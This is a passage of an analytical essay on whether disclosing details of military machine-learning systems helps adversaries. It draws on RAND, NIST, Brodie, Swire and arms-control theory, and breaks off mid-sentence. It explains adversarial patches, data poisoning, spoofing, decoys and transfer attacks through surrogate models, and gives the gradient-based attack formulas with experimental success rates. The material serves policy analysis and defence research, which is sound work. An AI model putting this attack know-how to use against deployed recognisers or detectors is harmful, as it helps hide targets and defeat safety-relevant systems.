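# Disclosure of Military AI Systems as an Aid to Adversaries

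## What can be disclosed about a military AI system, and the argument against disclosing it

Armed forces use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for work ranging from recruitment and logistics to surveillance and targeting. Disclosing such a system means deliberately releasing information about it to the public, a rival, an ally or an inspector, as opposed to losing that information through theft, leaks or capture on the battlefield. The practice is older than AI. Marijan (2025) notes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that states report arms transfers, though inconsistently, and that some have exchanged figures on nuclear delivery systems and approximate numbers of warheads. Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures because they are meant to lower the risk of unintended conflict.

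When a military system uses machine learning, information that helps a neighbour or an ally judge whether it is safe may also help an enemy fool it, jam it or hide from it. This conflict is called the transparency-security trade-off. Its severity depends on what the state releases and to whom.

### One system, from sensor to reviewer

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study, examines attacks meant to hide objects from the US Defense Department's AI. In one hypothetical case, a force searches for a valuable piece of enemy equipment using cameras, imaging radar and receivers that pick up radio traffic. This section assumes that the equipment is an armoured vehicle and considers only the camera images.

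Software first prepares each frame, for example by resizing it. This preprocessing can also serve as a defence. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the same picture through the model at several sizes, because a pattern that fools the model at one size tends to fail at another.

The prepared frame then goes to the model, which is very probably a convolutional neural network, the standard type for images. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside them. To train the network, the developer shows it many labelled pictures and adjusts the weights until its answers match the labels. For each new frame, the trained model returns a location and a label, such as "tank".

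Data fusion then combines the camera's result with those from the radar and the radio receivers. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Fusion can fail on its own, as Zhang and colleagues show from the official investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded her previous track each time, so it had too little history to predict where she was going.

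The last stage is human review. No force has enough analysts to look at every picture, so the reviewers in the RAND scenario check only the positive detections. They never see a vehicle that the model misses, and a large number of false alarms takes up their time.

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similar chain to explain why fooling the model doesn't necessarily defeat the system. A car whose vision software reads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic or the driver brakes.

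At every stage the owner can release something vague or something exact:

| Part | General information | Detailed information |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Which missions use machine recognition; whether a person approves the result | Alert thresholds; reviewers' workload; procedure when a sensor fails |
| Sensors | Types of sensor carried | Frequency bands, resolution, usual height and angle of view; sensor dependency (reliance on one sensor, band or navigation signal) |
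| Preprocessing | That software resizes or filters the input | The exact steps and their order |
| Training data | Kinds of object, terrain and weather covered | The pictures and labels themselves |
| Model | The family it belongs to | The exact architecture; the weights |
| Data fusion | Which sensors contribute | The rule for settling disagreements |
| Test and evaluation (the trials that show what a system does, how well and where it fails) | Overall accuracy; the operating envelope, or range of conditions in which the system has worked | Results for each condition; records of failures |

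The danger of a disclosure depends on what the opponent can do with it, so the table does not rank danger from left to right. An opponent without engineers cannot use a file of weights, even though it is about as detailed as information gets. But one sentence about the training images can be enough for that opponent to fool the system with paint, as the next example shows.

### The basic attacks

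An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In one famous case the surface pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led an image classifier to report a rifle. To make such a thing, the attacker uses a model to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error. Nobody on a battlefield is likely to reach the pixels inside an enemy's camera, so the alteration has to go onto the object itself, as paint or a printed patch. (An intruder deep enough in the enemy's network to edit the pixels, as Zhang and colleagues point out, could do more destructive things there.)

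Cruder alterations count too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) of the US Army Cyber Institute describe a hypothetical enemy that learns a recogniser was trained on tanks in desert camouflage and repaints its own tanks in woodland colours. The enemy needs to know only one fact about the training data and doesn't need any mathematics.

Data poisoning means planting altered examples in the data that a model's owner will use to train it. In Starck and colleagues' example, an army that expects surveillance paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime. The other side trains its recognition model on photographs of these vehicles, and the model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war comes, the army removes the stars from its own vehicles and could even paint them on civilian ones to draw fire.

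Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. A transmitter that stores a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies can insert false information anywhere in the radar picture, and Zhang and colleagues note that this could deceive human analysts as well as software. A decoy is a physical false target, such as a plywood tank, and enough decoys will produce more false detections than reviewers can handle.

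These attacks require different information. An attacker using the radar transmitter must track the radar accurately but doesn't need to know the neural network's architecture. To use the red stars, an attacker must guess whose pictures the other side is collecting. Decoys work best for an opponent who knows how the reviewers work and how few there are, which are matters of doctrine. Only the computed patch draws directly on the model. A state that guards its model's weights but talks freely about its sensors has therefore protected itself against only one of these attacks, perhaps the least practical.

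### How much the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, grades attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, training data and settings. If the vehicle recogniser's owner has published it, for example, an attacker can download it and compute a patch against the same model that will look for the vehicle. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which architecture the recogniser uses but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and might drive different vehicles past the drone to see which ones provoke a response.

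The last term covers two different situations. NIST uses it for an attacker who can put inputs to the model and read its answers, as a customer of a cloud service can, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker with no access to the target. An army probing a hostile drone is much closer to the second case, because each query requires sending out a real vehicle, and the drone's response is hard to interpret and sometimes includes firing a missile.

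An attacker without access to a model can still develop an attack on a surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker trains or downloads. If the attack also works against the real target, researchers say that it transfers. Transfer is the main reason to suspect that secrecy about a model protects less than it seems to. If attacks transferred perfectly, an attacker with a good surrogate would have no use for the real model's weights.

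### Who argues against disclosure

The general argument against disclosure applies to any weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues in its discussion of monitoring and verification that states are reluctant to accept transparency that might calm a competitor because it "might also reveal vulnerabilities in one's own military forces". Marijan, who generally wants more transparency, gives a version specific to machine learning, writing that too much openness about how systems function "might reveal pathways for malicious actors to poison data or interfere with system operations".

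Zhang and colleagues recommend denying adversaries information, and advise the Defense Department to protect implementation details, above all the model's parameters and training data. Their own experiment gives this only modest support. In a note, they concede that knowing such details gave the attacker minor advantages and that results will vary from case to case, but they conclude that "Blue should not make Red's job any easier", where Blue is the owner and Red the opponent. This is a sensible default if secrecy has no drawbacks, but it is an open question whether that is so.

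The strongest statement about data is in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force. The committee warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, even without altering them, gains an important tool for finding ways to make the system fail in the field, including a system that passed its trials. Lohn likewise argues that a stolen copy of the model makes every other kind of attack easier to prepare.

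All of these people are analysts, engineers or serving officers, and none is setting out a government's policy. Marijan gives a second-hand account of governments' own attitudes. According to her, most states hesitate even to share information about what they are developing, and when they discuss exchanges on test and evaluation, they worry about the level of detail. Israel has said little about how the systems that generate targets for its forces in Gaza work, beyond denying that they select targets autonomously without human involvement. Such reticence is weak evidence for the argument against disclosure, though, because states have other motives for it. Marijan mentions the fear of giving away a technical lead, which a state could have even about a system with no weaknesses.

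### Four premises

Taken apart, the argument against releasing any particular item needs four things to be true:

1. The opponent lacks the information.
2. Having it would make an attack more effective, cheaper or quicker.
3. The owner cannot repair the weakness before the opponent exploits it.
4. The resulting loss is greater than the loss from the accidents that disclosure would have prevented.

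If any of these premises fails for an item, the case for withholding that item also fails, or at least needs other support. A premise can hold for some items and fail for others. On the first premise, Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone who hears of an image-recognition system can be nearly certain that it uses a convolutional network, so a state that announces this tells its enemies nothing new. The premise is stronger for the network's weights, which nobody can guess.

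Most of the writing quoted above concerns the second premise. Information can raise an attack's success rate or merely save the attacker work. Zhang and colleagues stress the second effect, since an opponent without the training data has to find, label and curate a substitute. On success rates, the National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. That finding is no reason to relax about disclosure, because it assumes the traditional protections around those systems, and a government that published its weights would give opponents the access the committee assumed they would lack. The committee also allows that such attacks may succeed by transfer from a more accessible model, in which case both the protections and the disclosure matter less.

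Lohn wrote in 2020 that developers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning the way they patch ordinary software. According to the RAND study, which he co-authored, software patches can deliver most countermeasures, within hours once the patch is ready. The two claims are compatible because retraining a model against one known adversarial pattern is easy, but nobody knows how to remove the general susceptibility to such patterns. For disclosure, it matters whether an item exposes a specific pattern or the general susceptibility. The owner can also repair only what it has detected, and an attack that hides a vehicle triggers no alarm.

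The fourth premise gets the least attention. Zhang and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they advise the owner to weigh the burden of protecting details against the effect on attacks, but they leave accidents out of the comparison. Even if they and the National Academies committee are right about attackers, that is not enough to decide whether a state should publish the conditions in which its recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

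### Who receives the information

The premises also change depending on who receives the information. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which means that a military's own operators understand the system, from external transparency towards anyone else. Much official talk of transparent military AI refers only to internal transparency, which is not disclosure in the sense used here, and the argument against disclosure barely applies to it.

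Publication is the hardest form of disclosure to defend, because it cannot be undone and it reaches every possible opponent, including those the state has not thought of. It also reaches outside researchers who might find a fault before it kills someone.

Disclosure to a rival in confidence reaches fewer people, but a rival is the worst recipient because it may be the opponent the system is meant to find. Marijan thinks adversarial states are unlikely to tell each other how their systems function. Yet the rival's forces are also the most likely to meet the system at close quarters in a crisis, so this kind of disclosure may also do the most to prevent accidents.

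The second premise applies only indirectly to allies. An ally does not plan to attack the system, but the information could leak from the ally's networks, or the alliance could end. On the other hand, allied troops who operate beside a system, or in front of it, clearly need to know when it misidentifies people. Even so, Marijan finds it unclear how open states are willing to be with their allies.

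Inspectors are a special case because the state can let them see more than it allows them to pass on. The CNAS paper is about monitoring, so its worry applies to them directly, and Marijan considers a thorough external audit of military AI unlikely. But the strength of the objection depends on the terms of the inspection. An inspector who watches a trial and reports only whether the system passed gives an opponent very little to work with, and much less than one who takes the test data home.

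## When secrecy protects a weapon and when it does not

States had to decide how much to reveal about their weapons long before machine learning, and writers on strategy, cryptography, computer security and arms control have each proposed rules for disclosure. Although these writers did not have vehicle recognisers in mind, their rules help to judge what an opponent gains from a disclosure and how long the gain lasts.

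### Hard to copy, easy to counter

In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), the American strategist Bernard Brodie asked when a state should show a new weapon to impress a rival. His answer depends on how quickly the rival could respond. Some devices work mainly because the enemy has never met them. The Romans surprised the Carthaginian fleet with the corvus, a boarding bridge. Chlorine gas was a surprise in the First World War, although industry had long stored it in almost identical containers. An enemy who knows about such a device can soon copy or counter it, so secrecy gives the owner time between the first use and the countermeasure. Brodie writes that a state should "rarely or never" reveal such a device to make an impression. He allows for exceptions, such as a rival who would postpone an attack on learning that its favourite weapon could be countered, but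 thinks them unlikely.

Secrecy matters less for better aircraft and tanks because they take years of science and engineering to develop. A rival who learns a new bomber's speed and general design still cannot easily build one or stop one. The owner may still want to keep the bomber secret, since disclosure can prompt imitation, shorten the owner's lead, reveal tactical ideas and remove the element of surprise. But showing it can be worthwhile if the owner gets something in return.

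A machine-learning recogniser fits neither description because it is hard to copy, like the bomber, but may be easy to counter. Building one takes a large labelled dataset and a lot of engineering, yet a coat of paint may be enough to counter it, as in the example of the woodland-coloured tanks. Brodie could treat copying and countering together because bombers were hard to copy and to counter. The owner of a trained model has to consider each fact separately and ask whether disclosing it would make the model easy to counter, however hard the whole system is to copy.

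Another of Brodie's rules has the same problem. It is sensible for copying a weapon, which requires a great deal of detail, but countering one may require very little. Brodie thought that the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist, and that once a rival knows this, further disclosure helps it little unless it includes blueprints, production methods, detailed performance figures or an actual specimen. American security officers ignored this rule during the Second World War, when they forbade officers to mention radar long after the enemy was using it and made Brodie delete references to it from a book they had already cleared.

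### What open weapon design cost

Military secrecy about technology was fairly new when Brodie wrote. He found that governments did little to hide new weapons through most of the nineteenth century, even though guns and warships changed faster between 1855 and 1885 than in any similar period before or since. The London weekly *Engineering* printed cross-sections of new guns and discussed design mistakes in ships joining the Royal Navy. John Ericsson, who designed the *Monitor* in the American Civil War, insisted in 1868 that the public and foreign naval officers had watched such ships being built and that several foreign governments had received detailed working drawings. When the German government lent Krupp its testing ground at Meppen, the firm invited artillery experts from all the main powers and offered to sell them the guns.

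So states can tolerate open weapon designs, at least under some conditions. Private firms made most of the arms and needed foreign customers, and Britain, the technical leader for much of the period, disliked interfering with trade. This openness was dying out by 1906, when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* in secret.

Openness could also help rivals. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, left submarine experiments to richer countries until 1905, then approved the purchase of a boat as good as anyone's after his rivals had paid for the research. But some states ignored what they could see. The Austrians watched their Prussian allies use the breech-loading needle gun against Denmark in 1864 and had still not adopted it when the Prussians beat them at Sadowa two years later. A disclosure does no harm if the opponent fails to act on it, but no state should count on that.

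Secrecy can also hurt the side that keeps it. Secrecy around Asdic, the British device for finding submarines by sound, prevented general discussion of its limitations, and Brodie thinks this encouraged the British to neglect building escort ships. The Americans kept the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell close to its target, out of land artillery for almost two years in case the Germans recovered one. Brodie thinks this caution was probably justified, because the Germans might have used copies against Allied bombers.

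He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to disclose. But he deliberately leaves most other aims aside and weighs the costs of disclosure mainly against the benefit of displaying strength. A state that publishes where its recogniser fails is admitting a weakness, so his account of the costs applies to it much better than his account of the benefits.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

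Cryptographers follow a stricter rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows exactly how it works. Its users then need to hide only a key, a number they can replace. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when they lose one. And if they generate keys at random, they can calculate how much effort an enemy would need to guess one, whereas nobody can predict how hard a design will be to guess. The post concedes that armed forces often have no key available. A navy, for example, can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the route.

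The owner of a trained model could publish the architecture and hide the weights, but weights are harder to replace than a cryptographic key. Any random number of the right length will do as a new key, while new weights require training data, computing time and another round of trials. An attack prepared against the old model may also still work on the replacement, which will probably share many of the old model's weaknesses if the developers train it on the same pictures.

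The owner cannot calculate the attacker's effort either, because a surrogate model that only roughly resembles the target may be good enough to prepare an attack that also works on the real system, whereas a nearly correct cipher key is normally useless. Experiments are needed to find out how often such attacks transfer.

The principle is still good advice about which secrets to depend on. A commander can change a drone's route, its hours of flight or its alert threshold overnight, and each change makes the enemy's earlier intelligence less useful. Retraining the model takes much longer. If an enemy could defeat the system by learning what was in the training pictures, the system is fragile even if its owner discloses nothing, because the enemy could get the same information through theft or capture.

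### Swire's model

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been chief privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers, by pointing out a weakness that they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders to fix the weakness or warn others. The answers give four cases:

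| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire argues that the owner of a military system can identify its own people and order them to install a better defence, so publication helps defenders little. That is convincing as long as everyone who needs the information serves under one command. It is less convincing for accidents, which may also kill allied troops, airline crews or the rival's own patrols, none of whom the owner commands. If "defence" includes keeping these people safe, some disclosures about military AI belong in Swire's information-sharing category, where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders and the two effects have to be weighed against each other.

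The amount of help to attackers depends on how well secrecy was working beforehand. An earlier draft sets out this reasoning at length. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, begins with a pit covered by leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom, and considers what would make it stop working:

1. **The number of attacks.** The pit is most likely to catch someone on a first visit. A trespasser who has already got past it knows where to step.
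2. **What the attacker learns.** In the 2004 article Swire calls this L. It is high for the pit, because anyone who escapes can see the hole, and low for a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing.
3. **How well attackers share it.** If the first trespasser radios his friends, their first visit is no longer a first attack in the relevant sense.
4. **How often the defender changes the defence.** An owner who fills in the old pits and digs new ones at random makes every visit resemble a first attack again. A change of cipher key has the same effect. Swire would keep changing the defence as long as the extra security is worth the extra trouble.

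These factors interact. Swire points out that if attackers learn nothing, the trap works as well on the hundredth attack as on the first. Even when they learn a lot, each new attacker starts from nothing if earlier ones can't share what they learned.

By these criteria, secrecy protects most computer systems poorly. Attacks take few resources, and attackers learn from failures and share what they learn at once. The US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote the draft. Secrecy protects a large air defence system better. An attacker who doesn't know whether it must knock out three control centres or five cannot rehearse the full attack, and small probes won't reveal how the whole system will respond.

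The model gives only rough answers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, called it "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks the factors high or low without attaching numbers. Shostack worried most about L, because a defender who underestimates how fast attackers learn will keep relying on a secret the attackers have already worked out. Swire accepted that L is often hard to estimate and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy.

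Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison between computers and pits. Aitel (2004) asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Anyone can see that a chair is missing, but the owner of a hacked computer may not notice the attack. This matters for the fourth factor, because the owner then has no reason to change anything. Aitel also objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker lacks continuous access. For military AI, Aitel's objection holds for a model that the enemy has downloaded, and Swire's reply holds for one that stays inside a drone.

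There is some evidence from ordinary software that publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on vulnerabilities revealed through full disclosure with attacks on those revealed through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The attackers were a large population of hackers, so the result is a poor guide to how much disclosure would help a single army with its own laboratories. But it is evidence against the assumption that determined attackers already know everything useful.

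### The arms-control version of the trade-off

Brodie and Swire consider an owner deciding alone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), centres its theory of bargains between rivals on the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, state B might arm itself in secret. State A can tolerate this, respond with war or an arms race, or offer B a deal in exchange for restraint. If B accepts monitoring, A is more likely to catch it cheating, but A may also learn things that would help it fight B.

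Call the level of monitoring τ, the chance that A detects an attempt to arm that hasn't yet succeeded. With the notation slightly simplified, B will keep the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k on an attempt, which succeeds in that period with probability λ. Success gives B its payoff from a conflict once armed, W, instead of its payoff when A punishes it, P. The left-hand side is what B risks, where S is the surplus both sides save by avoiding arming and war. B loses its share of S if it succeeds, because everyone then sees the new arms, or if monitoring catches it earlier. The discount factor δ is less than one. This inequality, the transparency requirement, sets a minimum for τ.

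The security requirement sets a maximum:

1 + δF(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here F(τ) is A's payoff from fighting with what it has learned, and N is B's payoff without a deal if its attempt to arm fails. The right-hand side is the total value of the dispute over all periods, counting each period as 1. If A could do very well by attacking, and B could do well by shutting out the monitors and arming, there isn't enough value to keep both in the deal. More monitoring never lowers F(τ) and may raise it. When A's own intelligence isn't good enough, a deal with cooperative monitoring is therefore possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring gave away nothing useful in a fight, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

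Coe and Vaynman test this on three historical cases, the first of which is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have shown how to get past his guards. The office that hid the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams.

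Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but they failed to limit armies and air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister described its depleted war stocks.

During the Cold War, satellites let each superpower check limits on missiles in silos without the other's help, but checking limits on mobile missiles required inspectors. An early American proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere" frightened the Soviets and eventually the Americans too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor at a production site that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

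Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety and estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but it doesn't mean that it caused all of that arming. The missile treaty is perhaps the best evidence, because the same two states failed to agree under one inspection scheme and agreed under another. But the Soviet leadership had also changed in between. In Iraq's case, many people believed that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation because Koblentz found nothing in the record to support it.

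A state that chooses to publish without having promised to limit its arms has no compliance to prove, so no minimum applies and it can release one test result or none. The danger that sets the maximum remains. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and warn that a reader may infer more from a report than its author meant to release.

Their assumption that a state already reveals whatever it would benefit from revealing fits safety information badly. When disclosure helps prevent accidents, part of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been shot, and they may be foreigners. A government that counts only its own advantage will therefore release too little. Swire similarly suspects that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competition.

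Separating useful information from dangerous information may also be harder than it was for missiles. The sensor at the production site worked because what the Americans wanted to know was different from what the Soviets wanted to hide. With a recogniser, the same information can be both useful and dangerous. A friendly convoy needs the record showing that the software misreads its trucks in snow, but an enemy who sees that record learns to move in snow.

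### Three systems compared

Suppose that a state owns a missile seeker that it has never used in war, a classifier on an aircraft that photographs an opponent's territory every day, and an image model that anyone can query over the internet. An attack here is any attempt to fool the software. Swire's factors then give roughly this:

| | Missile seeker at first use | Surveillance classifier | Model open to queries |
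|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacks | None | Many | Thousands, at little cost |
| What each teaches (L) | A good deal, once missiles start to hit or miss | Little, unless the owner visibly reacts | A good deal, because the model returns an answer |
| Sharing among attackers | Quick within one army | Quick, but there is little to share | Quick and worldwide |
| Changes by the owner | Unlikely before the first salvo | Possible between flights | Possible at any time, but anyone can test the new version |
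| Value of secrecy | High, then falling | High while L stays low | Low for the model's behaviour |

Brodie and Swire agree that if a cheap decoy would defeat the seeker, its owner should hide that fact at least until the first salvo, when secrecy is most useful. After that, the enemy can study the wreckage and will know which decoys worked.

Secrecy can protect the classifier even though the opponent encounters it every day, because someone who sees the aircraft learns nothing about its software. The opponent could park a repainted truck under the flight path every morning for a year without learning whether the classifier had detected it. Brodie would probably consider the classifier a poor candidate for secrecy, because he thought the case for secrecy weakens once an aircraft flies in full view, but Swire's hidden camera is the better comparison here.

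The opponent does learn something when the owner acts on the classifier's findings, by striking the truck or publishing the photographs. Swire describes how British intelligence faced this problem in the First World War after deciphering a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that they could use the telegram without revealing that they could read German codes. By the same reasoning, disclosure is unusually damaging for the classifier, because the opponent could learn from a published failure record what it had not learned from a year of daily flights.

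On Swire's account, secrecy about the behaviour of the model open to queries is nearly pointless, because attackers can try things until something works. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries suggests that this needn't take long. The owner can reduce the number of attempts by limiting queries or closing accounts, but can do little to limit what attackers learn from each one (L) while the model still gives useful answers. Brodie's rule about weapons that are easy to counter would favour hiding the model's weaknesses, but he also saw little point in guarding what a rival already knows. The weights are a separate matter, since queries don't give them to attackers, and only experiments can show how much they would help. These points matter to the armed forces only if they use the same model or a closely related one.

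Coe and Vaynman's theory addresses the separate question of whether a rival could check a promise about each system. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar impact, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. By that standard, the seeker and the classifier would be hard to limit. A rival would need to see code or test data to verify a limit on their software, and would probably learn how to defeat them in the process. A rival can check the public model's behaviour by querying it, without sending an inspector, much as spies once counted battleships, but queries won't show whether the owner's army uses the model to choose targets.

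Kerckhoffs's principle conflicts with Brodie's advice most directly over the seeker. A cryptographer would say that a seeker that works only while the enemy doesn't know the right decoy is badly designed, and that hiding the weakness doesn't fix it, but Brodie would still hide it. The cryptographer's advice is best for an engineer who can still change the seeker. An officer who has to go to war with it is better off following Brodie, and how long the weakness must stay secret depends on how soon the engineer can supply a repair.

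## What knowledge of the model adds to an attack

The second premise of the argument against disclosure is that the information would make an attack more effective, cheaper or quicker. Researchers can test this for facts about the model itself by attacking the same model several times and varying what the attacker knows. Their results are easier to follow with some knowledge of how an attacker calculates an adversarial example and when the calculation requires the model.

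### The calculation

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a picture to make the loss as large as possible. The attacker must also limit the size of the change, because anyone can defeat a recogniser by blacking out the whole picture.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, give a general formula. For a model that assigns labels, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

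maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The model is f, its weights are θ, and L is the loss. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the limit on it. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers often let each one change by up to 4, 8 or 16. Someone painting a patch on a vehicle would limit the patch's area instead, but the rest of the calculation would be much the same.

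Attackers usually work in steps. The slopes that show how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel make up the gradient, written ∇L, and each step moves every pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss:

new picture = clip(old picture + α · sign(∇L))

"Clip" means keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while projected gradient descent takes many and recalculates the gradient at each one.

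### Why attacks transfer

The gradient depends on the target model's weights, so an attacker who lacks them can't calculate it, and random changes are a poor substitute. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested random noise against seven detectors of AI-generated images. It lowered the detectors' scores, which measure how reliably they rank fakes above real pictures, by 10 to 16 per cent. Changes of the same maximum size lowered the scores by 65 to 87 per cent when the researchers calculated them using other detectors' weights in place of the target's.

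Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) offer an explanation in *Defense That Attacks*. They compared ordinary image models with models that had gone through adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. For a picture of an ostrich, a defended model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version of the same network relied more on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. An attack that disturbs the bird's body will probably affect any model that recognises ostriches, but an attack on the texture one network relies on may affect only that network. The evidence is mainly example pictures, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

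It would explain why an attacker can try too hard. Eddoubi and colleagues stopped after ten steps because longer calculations tend to exploit quirks of the surrogate, which makes the attack worse against anything else. They also attacked several surrogates at once, by maximising the average loss over M models:

(1/M) · [L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) + … + L_M(x + δ)]

A change that raises all these losses together is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model.

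### RAND's five attackers

Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what each piece of knowledge is worth. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73 per cent of its test pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker a different amount of knowledge each time:

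| What the attacker knows | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8 |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10 |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Neither | 55 | 18 |

These figures offer some support to both sides of the argument. Every extra piece of knowledge helped the attacker, which supports the case for secrecy. But an attacker who knew nothing about the model still did 85 per cent of the damage that full knowledge allowed, and cut the model's accuracy to below 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues consider even the weakest of these attacks good enough to disrupt an operation.

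Knowing the architecture alone added 3 points for an attacker, and knowing the data alone added 2. Knowing both added 8, which is 3 more than the sum of the separate gains. If larger models behave the same way, a state that releases the architecture one year and the data the next will help attackers more than it would expect from judging each release separately. However, a difference of a few points on one model is weak evidence that they do.

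Zhang and colleagues warn that the experiment is thin evidence for most conclusions about military systems. The target was a toy model with no defence, and the attacker could edit its input pixels directly. The attackers' ignorance was also rather mild. For example, the one who had the data but not the architecture used a network with 32 hidden layers against a target with 64. When the researchers heavily blurred the ignorant attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the attack did 2 points less damage. The more recent *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) took a similar approach to detectors of AI-generated images and found them still highly vulnerable when the attacker knew neither the training data nor the detection method.

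Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of making an attacker's knowledge less useful. In the first, the owner divides the training pictures among several models, uses one and keeps the others in reserve in case an enemy steals its weights. After a switch to a reserve model, the thief no longer has the weights of the model in use, but dividing the pictures also produces worse models. With three models that had each seen a third of the pictures, an attacker without the weights reduced accuracy to 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the single model. That is barely better than the 8 per cent that would remain after an attack by someone with the weights.

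In the second, the owner scrambles each picture before it reaches the model, for instance by shuffling its pixels in a secret order. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. The secret order resembles a cryptographic key, which a trained model otherwise lacks. But shuffling reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent, and the owner would have to retrain the model to change the order.

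### Does the attacker need the right architecture?

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, ran a much larger test on software that detects manipulated pictures of faces. They trained 60 detectors by combining six backbones (the main networks on which developers build), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. Three backbones were convolutional networks and three were transformers, the other main family of image networks. Pretraining is the general training a network receives before training for its specific job, here on either everyday photographs or faces.

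An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised a picture as fake then classified it as real. Both attacks succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time when they used the target's own weights. When they used another detector as a surrogate for the target, the average success rate was 7 per cent for AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness, and 20 per cent for CW-EOT, which looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

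This loss from not knowing the model is far larger than the one RAND found. One likely reason is that Mamede and colleagues averaged over surrogates of every kind, including many that barely resembled the target, whereas RAND describes an attacker who was wrong only about the number of layers. RAND's single-step attack also had less opportunity to exploit features specific to its surrogate.

Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that were alike in their other measured properties, to see how much each kind of resemblance added to the success rate:

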